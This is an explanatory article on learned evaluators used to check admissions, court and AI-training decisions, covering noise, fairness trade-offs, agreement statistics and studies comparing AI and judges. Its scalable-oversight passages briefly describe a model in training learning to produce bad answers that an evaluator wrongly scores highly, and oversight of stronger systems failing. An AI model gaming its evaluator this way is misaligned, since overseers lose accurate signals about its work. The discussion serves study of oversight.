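# Learned evaluators as a check on high-stakes decisions: accuracy, fairness and exploitability

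## What a learned evaluator does and why one is proposed

A learned evaluator is a trained classifier or language model that gives a verdict on a decision, a submission or another system's output. It may sort university applications, flag a court ruling that departs from comparable cases, or grade a chatbot's answer as true or false. AI developers routinely use evaluators to grade the output of models in training, at volumes no human staff could read. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that a language model would score applicants' essays alongside a human reader. The University of California campuses and the University of Southern California rely on human readers alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026).

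The reference verdict is the standard for judging verdicts right or wrong, both the evaluator's and those of the people it might replace or assist. It could be the considered opinion of an expert panel, or a later outcome such as whether a released defendant came back to court.

### Three common forms

A classifier learns from past cases that carry a verdict. In *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening*, Keir, Hu and colleagues (2023) took the records of 22,258 applicants to the Zucker School of Medicine in New York. They described each applicant by 20 features, such as test scores, grade averages and hours of volunteering, and trained a set of decision trees on 60% of the records to predict whether the school had invited the applicant to an interview. On 4,452 records held back for testing, the model agreed with the school 88% of the time. However, the published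 figures imply that the school invited only about 17% of the test group, so a rule that rejected everybody would have agreed with it about 83% of the time. The school had also turned down 37% of the applicants the model would have invited. Keir and colleagues concede that medical admissions have no gold standard, so the 88% measures how closely the model imitated the committee, not whether the committee chose well.

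A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The reward model then assigns each answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores affects the probability, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A reward model therefore ranks answers but has no built-in pass mark, and anyone who wants a pass or fail verdict has to set one using reference verdicts.

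The third form is a general-purpose language model with a rubric. Someone writes the criteria in ordinary words, gives them to the model with the submission, and asks for a score or a verdict, often one criterion at a time. Because this can work without labelled cases, it is the quickest evaluator to set up and the easiest to revise, but an institution can also put one into service without any idea of its error rate. In practice, institutions combine the forms. Virginia Tech's model, for example, learned from both past essays and the scoring rubric (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, Associated Press).

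### Four jobs

The same trained model can do quite different work depending on where an institution puts it.

A learned evaluator can make the decision itself. Few institutions admit to this, and the line between recommending and deciding is blurry. *AI will now read your medical school application*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes how the Zucker School later had an AI screener read its roughly 5,000 yearly applications first. The screener sorts files into "yes", "no" and "further review", and the committee reads the about 1,500 to 2,000 files marked "yes" or "further review". Admissions leaders call the output a recommendation, but it is hard to see how that differs from a decision for an applicant marked "no" whose file the committee never discusses.

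A learned evaluator can audit human decisions. At Virginia Tech, one person and one model each score an essay on a 12-point scale. The model's score has no direct effect, but if the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reviews the essay. Under the old system of two human readers, a third reviewed it only when their scores differed by more than four points.

A learned evaluator can also audit an AI system's decisions or supply the training signal for another model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes a check that catches a finished model saying something false from a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy. The evaluator's mistakes are easier to exploit when it is used for training. An applicant who submits one file a year learns little from a rejection, but a model in training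 produces many answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. It can therefore learn to give bad answers that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly.

### Inconsistent people, expensive people

The best-documented reason for wanting an evaluator is that human judges disagree with one another, and with themselves, far more than most institutions suppose. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) collects the evidence. In a University of Chicago podcast about the book, Sunstein explains the difference between bias and noise with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads five pounds heavy every morning is biased, while a noisy scale gives readings that scatter in no particular direction. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the book divides noise into three kinds. Level noise is one judge being harsher on average than another, pattern noise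 is judges reacting differently to particular cases, and occasion noise is one person giving different answers on different days.

The sentencing studies are the most striking. Econlib's review of the book recounts a 1977 survey in which 47 judges considered the same burglary and recommended anything from thirty days to five years in prison. In a 1981 study that the podcast describes, some 200 judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in three of them. In one case, the mean term was 8.5 years and the harshest was life. The podcast also mentions one asylum judge who admitted 5% of applicants and another who admitted 88%. Those judges decided different real cases, which may explain part of the gap, so the studies that used identical cases are better evidence. Admissions decisions vary similarly. In the Zucker data, about half of the applicants to whom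 reviewers had given middling scores received an invitation.

A program with fixed weights and no random element returns the same output for the same input, so it removes this kind of scatter entirely. Sunstein makes this point in the podcast and adds that such a program may still be biased. Language models, however, can return different scores when they are run twice or the rubric is reworded, so buyers can't assume they are consistent without measuring it. Keir and colleagues warn that reducing variability may even make systemic bias worse. This is plausible because the prejudices of a hundred readers partly cancel out, whereas a single evaluator applies whatever it has learned to every file.

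Institutions can also reduce noise without an evaluator by averaging the independent opinions of six or twelve people, which works well, as Sunstein says of juries. To measure its noise, an institution can run what USApp's *Book Review* describes as a noise audit, in which the same people judge a set of cases and someone studies how much their judgments vary. But each extra opinion requires another person to read the case, and institutions are short of time for reading.

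A study cited by the AAMC estimated that screening at New York University's medical school takes more than 6,000 hours of faculty time a year. Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places, each with four short essays. Its vice provost told Gecker that the model can process 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes two minutes per essay, and that it saves at least 8,000 hours. That is close to the roughly 7,700 hours saved by removing one of two readings from about 230,000 essays. The university expected to send out decisions a month earlier. The University of Michigan hires 125 to 150 part-time readers for over 115,000 applications at a cost of $500,000 a year, or a little over four dollars an application, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. Even allowing for permanent staff, whose pay that sum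 may not include, cost alone seems a weak reason to hand over a decision that can shape someone's life, and speed and consistency are better reasons.

### The proposal for fairness

In 2025 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued for going much further in a Wall Street Journal article, *Bring Algorithms into the Admissions Office*. He wrote that choosing whom to admit, hire or promote is "a classic statistical problem" rather than a philosophical exercise, and that machine learning solves it better than a committee does. As evidence, he cited a 2017 bail study in which algorithmic recommendations could cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, a model that matched or beat radiologists at reading chest X-rays, and his own work with dozens of firms, where hiring tools cut regrettable attrition by 47%.

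Under the plan, as quoted by Boing Boing, the algorithm would train on grades, test scores, essays, family income and school resources, and learn which of these predict success within each subgroup of applicants. Course rigour might matter more than test scores for a black student at a public school in rural Georgia, and the depth of advanced courses might be decisive for a prep-school applicant from the Boston suburbs. This is attractive because it lets the same grade mean different things in different circumstances.

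The same article raises the objection that an evaluator trained on past decisions can reproduce the prejudices in them. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its screening with a program built on past admissions. The program repeated the prejudices in those records, denying interviews to an estimated 60 candidates a year because of their sex or ethnicity. Sorting applicants into subgroups does not help if the measure of success reflects old advantages.

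Fryer could answer that St George's copied human decisions, while he wants to predict results. That works only if people agree on which result to predict, as they do in his three examples of a new arrest, a disease and a resignation. A university must first choose among grades, earnings, service to a region and much else. It must also choose between competing definitions of fairness. These choices look much like the philosophical exercise he wanted to avoid. Applicants also work on their essays for months to get a better evaluation, which patients don't do with a chest X-ray.

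### The proposal for truth

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) makes a parallel proposal for statements by AI systems. It proposes norms or laws under which these systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would judge which statements qualify, in order to guide developers during training, certify systems before release and adjudicate complaints afterwards. They could be a small group of experts, a decentralised crowd like Wikipedia's, or a set of AI systems.

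There are two reasons to use AI systems as evaluators under this proposal. The first is the number of statements to check. If a system utters a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, estimating that rate takes at least thousands of inputs, and Evans and colleagues think it impractical to check so many by hand. They suggest using a quick procedure to predict what a full investigation would conclude, and investigating fully only when a statement is uncertain or contested. The quick procedure is in effect a learned evaluator. The second reason is that a system may come to understand a subject better than its evaluators. They can then either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of its understanding, or accept those claims, and leave it free to lie. Trusted AI systems could evaluate untrusted ones, but people would still have to establish which systems deserve trust.

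Evans and colleagues worry most that political interests could capture the evaluators and use truthfulness standards for censorship or propaganda. They also recommend measuring how often an AI system states falsehoods on average and how bad its falsehoods are in the worst case. Both measures also apply to the evaluator.

### Scalable oversight

In AI safety research, this problem falls under scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably or affordably check unaided. An early formulation from 2016, restated in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), concerns how to use people's limited time for oversight effectively. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on the limits of human ability, defining scalable oversight as supervising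 systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills.

Both lead to learned evaluators, but in different ways. If a model produces a million answers during training, a person would need over 33,000 hours to read them at Virginia Tech's rate of two minutes each. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of such frequent human evaluation among the practical reasons for scalable oversight. Usually, people judge a sample and a reward model extends their judgements to the rest. Where people lack the ability to judge the answers, more of their judgements will not help. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two alternatives. A strong model can produce the feedback itself, following principles that people have written, or a critic model can point out flaws so that a human annotator can judge work that would otherwise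 be too hard. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, is a similar approach.

It is uncertain how well this works for systems much stronger than their judges. Encouragingly, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better on hard questions than either the assistant or the people alone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system in four games. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in the best game and 9.4% in the worst, and the rates fell further against stronger systems. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. This presumably refers to more elaborate schemes, since reward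 models are ordinary practice.

### Two claims and an invented university

Whether to use a learned evaluator depends largely on two claims, which can both be true. An evaluator can make fewer errors than people do on ordinary cases, and interested parties can still exploit it. An interested party is anyone who gains from a particular verdict, such as an applicant, a litigant, an audited institution or an AI model in training. Average error measures the first claim and is the share of wrong verdicts on cases as they ordinarily arise. Error under pressure measures the second and is the share of wrong verdicts when an interested party has shaped the submission to get a favourable verdict.

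In an invented example, a university draws up a shortlist from 10,000 applicant files, of which 2,000 merit a place according to the reference verdict. Human readers wrongly accept 10% of the other 8,000, or 800 files, while the evaluator wrongly accepts 4%, or 320. The evaluator also wrongly rejects 10% of the 2,000 deserving files, or 200. Its average error is therefore 520 files in 10,000, or 5.2%. The readers' average error is at least 8%, because that figure leaves out any deserving applicants they rejected. The evaluator's shortlist has 2,120 names, about 15% of which should not be there.

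On these figures, the university would be right to prefer the evaluator, provided next year's files resemble this year's. The 4% figure comes from files whose authors were not writing for the evaluator. If authors start writing for it, the files will differ from this year's, and the number of undeserving ones that pass could rise well above 320.

The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had used an automatic scorer to rate the grammar and writing quality of application essays since 2019. The university has since dropped the practice. A spokesperson told the student newspaper that widespread AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications* (2026). That explanation is weaker evidence than a measured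 error rate, and the many complaints the university received about the scoring may also have played a part. The ratings could have lost value even if no applicant was trying to beat the scorer, because a tool that polishes prose for human readers also raises the marks from a program that rewards polish.

Human readers have the same trouble. Georgia Tech received 68,000 supplemental essays the year before it dropped the requirement. It did so partly because of AI, but its admissions director told WSB-TV (*Georgia universities remove essay requirements as applicant numbers rise*) that published advice on what admissions officers like had also made the essays start to sound the same. A fair comparison therefore needs to test both the evaluator and human readers on submissions that someone has shaped to win, rather than giving the people only honest files.

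## Deciding what counts as a fair or true verdict

The invented university's error rates depended on a reference verdict that 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants merited a place. Somebody has to decide what merit means and which mistakes matter, then produce that verdict. Different choices can double or halve the measured error of the same evaluator.

An even earlier choice is whether to judge people at all. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) point out in *Fair-Enough AI* that an institution can also share out a scarce good by lottery, queue or taking turns. They think this may be wiser when little separates the deserving from the rest, or when the available measures of merit are too noisy to tell them apart. A university could, for example, judge only which applicants are able to finish the course and then draw lots among them. The evaluator's question would be easier and have a clearer answer.

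### What "fair" can mean

Equal treatment of like cases means that two submissions that match in every relevant respect get the same verdict. An evaluator breaks this rule if it gives the same essay a 9 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, or if the score changes with the writer's name. The hard part is deciding which respects are relevant, for instance whether two applicants with the same grades are alike if one of them worked nights to support a family.

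Calibration within groups applies to evaluators that give probabilities. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it as a match between predicted and actual rates within every group. If an evaluator gives some members of a group a 70% chance of reoffending, about 70% of them should reoffend. If the actual rate for the same score differs between groups, a judge has a reason to treat two defendants with that score differently according to their group. Predictive parity is the version for yes-or-no verdicts. It requires the share of accepted people who deserved acceptance, the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in each group.

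The equal error rates criterion requires an evaluator to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR) in every group. The FPR is the share of undeserving people whom the evaluator accepts, and the FNR is the share of deserving people whom it rejects. Whether a false positive helps or harms someone depends on what "positive" means. In admissions it gives an applicant an undeserved place, but in bail decisions, where a "positive" is a defendant labelled high risk, it puts the defendant under undeserved suspicion.

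Some people want the same share of each group to be accepted, regardless of the reference verdicts. This standard, called statistical parity, suits hiring and admissions better than crime prediction, and the law sometimes requires it.

Procedural fairness concerns how an institution reached its verdict: whether the person affected could put their case, whether anyone considered it, and whether they received reasons they could dispute. An evaluator could match the reference verdict on every file and still be procedurally unfair, and comparing verdicts would not reveal this. In its 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which Bambauer and Zarsky criticise as vague, the White House promised people an explanation and a human alternative. In some settings the law also requires a hearing. However, giving reasons makes an evaluator easier to game, because an applicant who learns exactly why it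 rejected a file also learns what to change in the next one. Bambauer and Zarsky therefore count steps against gaming as a loss of transparency.

### Why the statistical criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, and that when the groups reoffend at different rates, the pattern Northpointe defended inevitably leads to an imbalance of the kind ProPublica found.

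The proof is a matter of counting. Let *p* be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who deserve a positive verdict. In a group of N people, pN are deserving, and the evaluator accepts pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The PPV fixes how many undeserving people come in alongside them, since there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong acceptances for each correct one. Dividing the wrong acceptances by the (1 − p)N undeserving people in the group gives

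FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose an evaluator has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both of these groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserving (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Deserving and accepted | 400 | 160 |
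| Undeserving | 500 | 800 |
| Undeserving but accepted | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An accepted applicant is equally likely to be deserving whichever group they come from, and a deserving applicant has the same chance of being accepted in both groups. But an undeserving applicant from group A is four times as likely to be accepted as one from group B.

Equalizing the groups' false positive rates would make the evaluator's decisions worse in other ways. Lowering group A's rate to 0.05 while keeping its PPV at 0.8 would mean rejecting 80% of the group's deserving applicants instead of 20%. Raising group B's rate to 0.20 would mean accepting 160 undeserving applicants, who would make up half of those accepted from that group.

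Chouldechova's figures for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, show the same pattern. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Equalising the false positive rates while holding the PPV at 59% for both groups would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times higher for black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. If a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, the group with the higher base rate serves more time, including members who would never have offended again.

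She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups. Even a small difference makes many more combinations of error rates possible, and an institution can create this difference by setting a different cut-off score for each group. But two people with identical scores could then receive different verdicts, which looks like a breach of equal treatment.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score among deserving people in each group, and the same average among undeserving people. An evaluator can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a human committee is open to the same criticism as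 an algorithm.

Under the theorem, some imperfect evaluators are still less unfair than others. If the PPV in the example rises to 0.95 and the FNR falls to 0.05, the two false positive rates fall to 0.05 and about 0.01. A more accurate evaluator makes fewer errors, so improving it is often a better use of money than arguing about who should bear them, although an institution still has to decide that for the errors that remain.

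### Where reference verdicts come from

All of these quantities, including the base rates, depend on the reference verdict. If that verdict is skewed against a group, an evaluator can appear to satisfy a fairness criterion while treating the group badly.

Past human decisions are the easiest verdicts to obtain for testing an evaluator, because institutions already have them on file. They also reflect any prejudice that went into them, as the records at St George's did, so an evaluator that avoided the prejudice would score lower when tested against them.

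An expert panel can judge each case without seeing what the institution decided. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three annotators marked each of 1,994 AI-generated answers as right, partly right or wrong, after first reaching 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. They agreed well, but they had the correct answer in front of them. On a borderline application or a disputed ruling, experts may disagree on principle, and the usual practice of merging their votes into one "gold label" hides that disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that this practice can lead an institution to pick an evaluator that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. Keeping the individual votes is safer, because disagreeing with a two-to-one decision can then count less against the evaluator than disagreeing with a unanimous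 one.

Adding language models to the panel is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. A large panel can be worth only a few independent votes, a problem discussed in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

Later outcomes have the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of the file. However, an institution has data only on outcomes that someone records. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but their data show only who was caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the recorded base rates will differ even if the true rates are the same. Some outcomes are missing altogether, such as what a jailed defendant would have done on bail or how a rejected applicant would have done at the university.

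A convenient outcome can also be the wrong one to test against. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a medical algorithm that used patients' past health costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the data had declined treatment more often, for financial and other reasons, so they looked healthier than equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore steered doctors towards offering Black patients less care, though it might have done very well in a test against future costs.

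The last source is a check in which a tester changes only the applicant's name or group, such as stated sex, in a real submission and compares the verdicts on the two versions. If the changed detail is irrelevant and the verdicts differ, at least one of them is wrong. The tester doesn't have to know which one, so the check can be done without consulting experts or waiting for outcomes. However, it cannot measure accuracy, because an evaluator that rejects every applicant would pass.

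The check also depends on which detail is altered. One advocacy group sent an online lender three fictional loan applications, identical apart from the college: Howard University, which is historically black, New Mexico State University, which the group treated as a Hispanic-serving institution, and New York University. The Howard graduate got a worse price than the New York University graduate. Bambauer and Zarsky find this result hard to interpret, because the two colleges also differ in entrance scores, employment rates and later income. They suggest comparing Howard with the University of Idaho, a mostly white college whose graduates have similar prospects. Changing only the applicant's name avoids most of this difficulty, but it misses any bias that works through the college, the postcode or the applicant's hobbies.

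### Facts and contested judgments

Existing records can settle whether a chatbot gave the wrong date for a treaty or a legal brief cited a case that does not exist. Two checkers who want opposite results will find the same records. The search may be slow, but an institution can pay for a thorough investigation of a sample and use the findings as reference verdicts for the rest.

More investigation does not settle a dispute about which kind of fairness matters most. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing between three tools for predicting which defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but more likely to exaggerate the risk posed by black and male defendants. The second makes slightly more mistakes about everyone but spreads them evenly. The third is as accurate as the first and spreads its mistakes as evenly as the second, but it needs far more sensitive personal data.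 Even if the court measured all of these properties precisely, it would still have to decide which matter most.

In practice, factual claims and value judgments are often mixed. "This drug is safe" sounds factual but includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Applying Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehood also requires a judgment about how high a probability of being false is too high. Many complaints about fairness are largely about facts, such as whether a reader opened the transcript or whether the committee applied the same grade threshold to two applicants. It therefore makes sense to break a verdict into parts, let the evaluator handle those with a checkable answer, and have someone with the proper authority decide the rest openly.

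### Agreement beyond chance

Whatever the source of the reference verdict, sellers of evaluators like to quote how often their product agrees with it. That percentage flatters an evaluator whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It is the proportion of agreement left after the removal of chance agreement:

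κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each of the two raters gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each accept 20% of files and agree on 85% of them. By chance alone, they would both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of files and both reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so P_e is 0.68 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53. In a batch of 200 files, they would both accept 25, both reject 145 and disagree on 30. An applicant accepted by one rater would have a 25 in 40 chance of being accepted by the other, or 62.5%, which is well below the 85% agreement rate. The same correction turns the 88% agreement of the Zucker School's admissions model into a kappa of roughly 0.6.

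*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, includes a similar case, in which 80% agreement on one dataset came with a kappa of 0.59. Across 13 studies, the median agreement between evaluators and experts was 83%, but that figure means little unless we know how common each verdict was. A kappa from one set of cases also does not carry over to another. In one study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked altered versions of them.

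A widely used scale from 1977 calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are only a convention, and agreement among the experts themselves is a better yardstick. In the study by Han and colleagues, pairs of human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.80, so an evaluator at 0.78 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. If the annotators had reached only 0.5, an evaluator at 0.78 would have deserved some suspicion, because it might have been reproducing one annotator's habits.

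Han and colleagues also warn against relying on correlation, which shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. In their example, an evaluator that marks everything 0.3 points too low correlates almost perfectly with people (0.95) but has a kappa of only 0.45. It ranks submissions well but fails many that should pass. Of the 54 language models they tested, 36 met their threshold for correlation, and 27 of those also agreed with the annotators about as well as people did, or better.

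Kappa becomes unstable when almost every verdict is the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of language models that extract reasoning from court judgments, found this with some of its own ratings. Suppose two raters each accept 20 files out of 1,000. If their acceptances overlap on two files, they agree on 96.4% of all files and kappa is 0.08. If they overlap on ten, agreement rises only to 98%, but kappa rises to 0.49. For rare verdicts, a buyer should ask for the four underlying counts: files both raters accepted, files both rejected, and files each accepted alone.

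### How many expert verdicts an evaluator can save

Expert verdicts are expensive, so a study may collect a few and use an evaluator for the rest, but the evaluator's bias can distort the result. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference corrects for this bias. The evaluator grades a large pool of cases, and experts grade a small random sample of them. The average gap between the two sets of grades on that sample is then used to correct the evaluator's average on the whole pool. The corrected figure has no systematic error. The remaining question is how many expert verdicts this saves.

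*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if an evaluator agrees with experts no more often than the system it grades is right, it can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed to measure that system's accuracy. This limit holds for any unbiased method, even with unlimited verdicts from the evaluator. An institution that needs about 400 expert verdicts to measure an error rate near 10% to within three percentage points would still need about 200.

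If a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, an evaluator can agree with the experts on 900 of the answers by catching all 100 mistakes but also rejecting 100 correct answers. Every answer it approves is then correct, but so are half of the 200 it rejects, and only an expert can tell which. In general, an evaluator multiplies the value of the expert sample by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. In this example ρ² is 0.44, so the multiplier is at most 1.8. When the evaluator is wrong at least as often as the system, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the multiplier cannot exceed two.

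High agreement does not help by itself. An evaluator that approved everything would also agree with the experts on 900 of these answers, but it would save nothing. An evaluator with high agreement can even rank systems in reverse order. If it answers yes-or-no questions correctly only where all the graded systems do too, every other correct answer a system gives contradicts it, so the best system ranks last. Dorner and colleagues found badly scrambled rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when GPT-4 supplied the answer key, even though it got 84% of the questions right.

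The result assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that the experts' sample is uniformly random, and that the evaluator is no more reliable than the system it grades but agrees with the experts at least half the time. Allowing the evaluator to express degrees of confidence helps somewhat, but the limit of two still holds for prediction-powered inference. In the experiments, the gain was usually well below two and clearly exceeded it only when leading models graded a much weaker one. The models tested are now old, but the theorem does not depend on any particular model.

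Evaluators can get round the limit in some situations, which suggests where they can be useful. Judging may be much easier than doing, as when a proof is hard to find but simple to check. A specialised evaluator may have plenty of training data. The evaluator may also be better than the system it grades, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the system can raise the limit from two to four. The hardest case for scalable oversight is a system better than anything available to judge it, and there the limit applies unless judging is easier than doing. However, the theorem only limits what an evaluator adds to the measurement of average performance. An evaluator that saves few expert verdicts may still be good at picking out individual cases for a person to look at.

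More recent work is similarly modest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using an evaluator only if ρ² is at least 0.4. At that threshold, 100 expert verdicts combined with the evaluator's scores are as informative as roughly 150 expert verdicts alone. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) suggests first using the evaluator's scores to organise a simple sample for people to judge.

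### "Fairer than humans"

Advocates of learned evaluators often claim that these systems are fairer than the people they would replace. One objection is that the claim has no meaning until somebody chooses a criterion of fairness. An evaluator may have the same positive predictive value in every group but less equal error rates than the committee, and supporters of each can then truthfully call their choice fairer. Bambauer and Zarsky complain that regulators leave the criterion open and then criticise developers for whichever kind of unfairness results.

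The usual reply is that some failures count as failures by any standard. Under no theory of fairness should a committee accept an application in the morning and reject an identical one in the afternoon, or let the typeface affect its verdict. An institution can test for the first failure by resubmitting old files, and for the second by changing details that everyone agrees are irrelevant, without settling what fairness is. It can run the same tests on its human readers.

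This reply seems right. It gives a committee and an evaluator a common test, and the evidence on sentencing suggests that many human judges would do badly on it. But consistency is only part of what people mean by fairness, since an evaluator can apply the same prejudice to every case. People also disagree about which details are irrelevant. Everyone would agree that the typeface is, but many would defend considering an applicant's family income, and Fryer's proposal depends on doing so. Some inconsistency may also be useful. Bambauer and Zarsky note that people who pursue different but equally valid aims make a system more pluralistic, and an applicant who fails to impress one kind of reader may impress another.

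Another problem with the objection is that one decision-maker can be better than another on every criterion at once. The theorems rule out perfection on all the statistical criteria together, but an evaluator can still be better calibrated than the committee and have lower and more equal error rates. In that case the order of priorities hardly matters. Where the results are mixed, the institution has to say which criterion it puts first, and it should do so before seeing the scores. Bambauer and Zarsky would accept almost any conscientious choice as "fair enough", provided the system is not needlessly bad in some other respect. That standard is lenient towards an institution that picks whichever criterion its favoured evaluator meets.

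## Testing whether the evaluator beats human judges and readers

An institution that has chosen its criterion still has to test whether an evaluator meets it better than the people who now do the job. Few studies have tested both on the same cases. Most come from courts, admissions offices and schools, and their results differ partly because they use different definitions of a right answer.

### Federal judges and two legal problems

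In 2016 Holger Spamann of Harvard and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model received the facts, the relevant law and a summary of the earlier decisions, and had to uphold or overturn the ruling.

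Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran reworded the prompt to try to make the model decide more like a judge, but it didn't work. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules as written, whoever benefits.

The 31 judges were split across four versions, about eight to each, so one judge deciding differently would change that version's result by 12 or 13 percentage points. The effect of sympathy was also modest. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by Posner, describes it as an influence "at the margins". Most importantly, the experiment had no reference verdict, so it can show which facts influenced the judges and the model, but not whether the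 judges or the model decided the appeal correctly.

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, does have a reference verdict. It repeats an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. Some judges were asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others were asked to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

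GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The French summary *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* compares the judges' score to a coin toss. With only 61 judges, chance could have moved their score by about 12 points either way, but the gap would still be very large.

*AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reports lower scores for most other language models. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50%. Whether AI outperforms judges on this problem therefore depends on the model, even among models from the same year.

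The perfect scores also cover only eight versions of one problem, which has two possible answers and a doctrine that points to one of them. Few disputes that reach a judge are so clear-cut. In the South Dakota versions, the "correct" answer is an interpretation of a flexible standard, and a judge who read it differently would count as wrong.

### When departing from the rule is good judging

Posner and Saran suggest that the 52% may reflect judges' discretion rather than carelessness. A standard gives judges some freedom, which they may use to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. On this view, the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because people can set aside a strict rule when it would lead to a bad decision. A Washington Post commentator, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*,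 wrote that the first experiment shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing.

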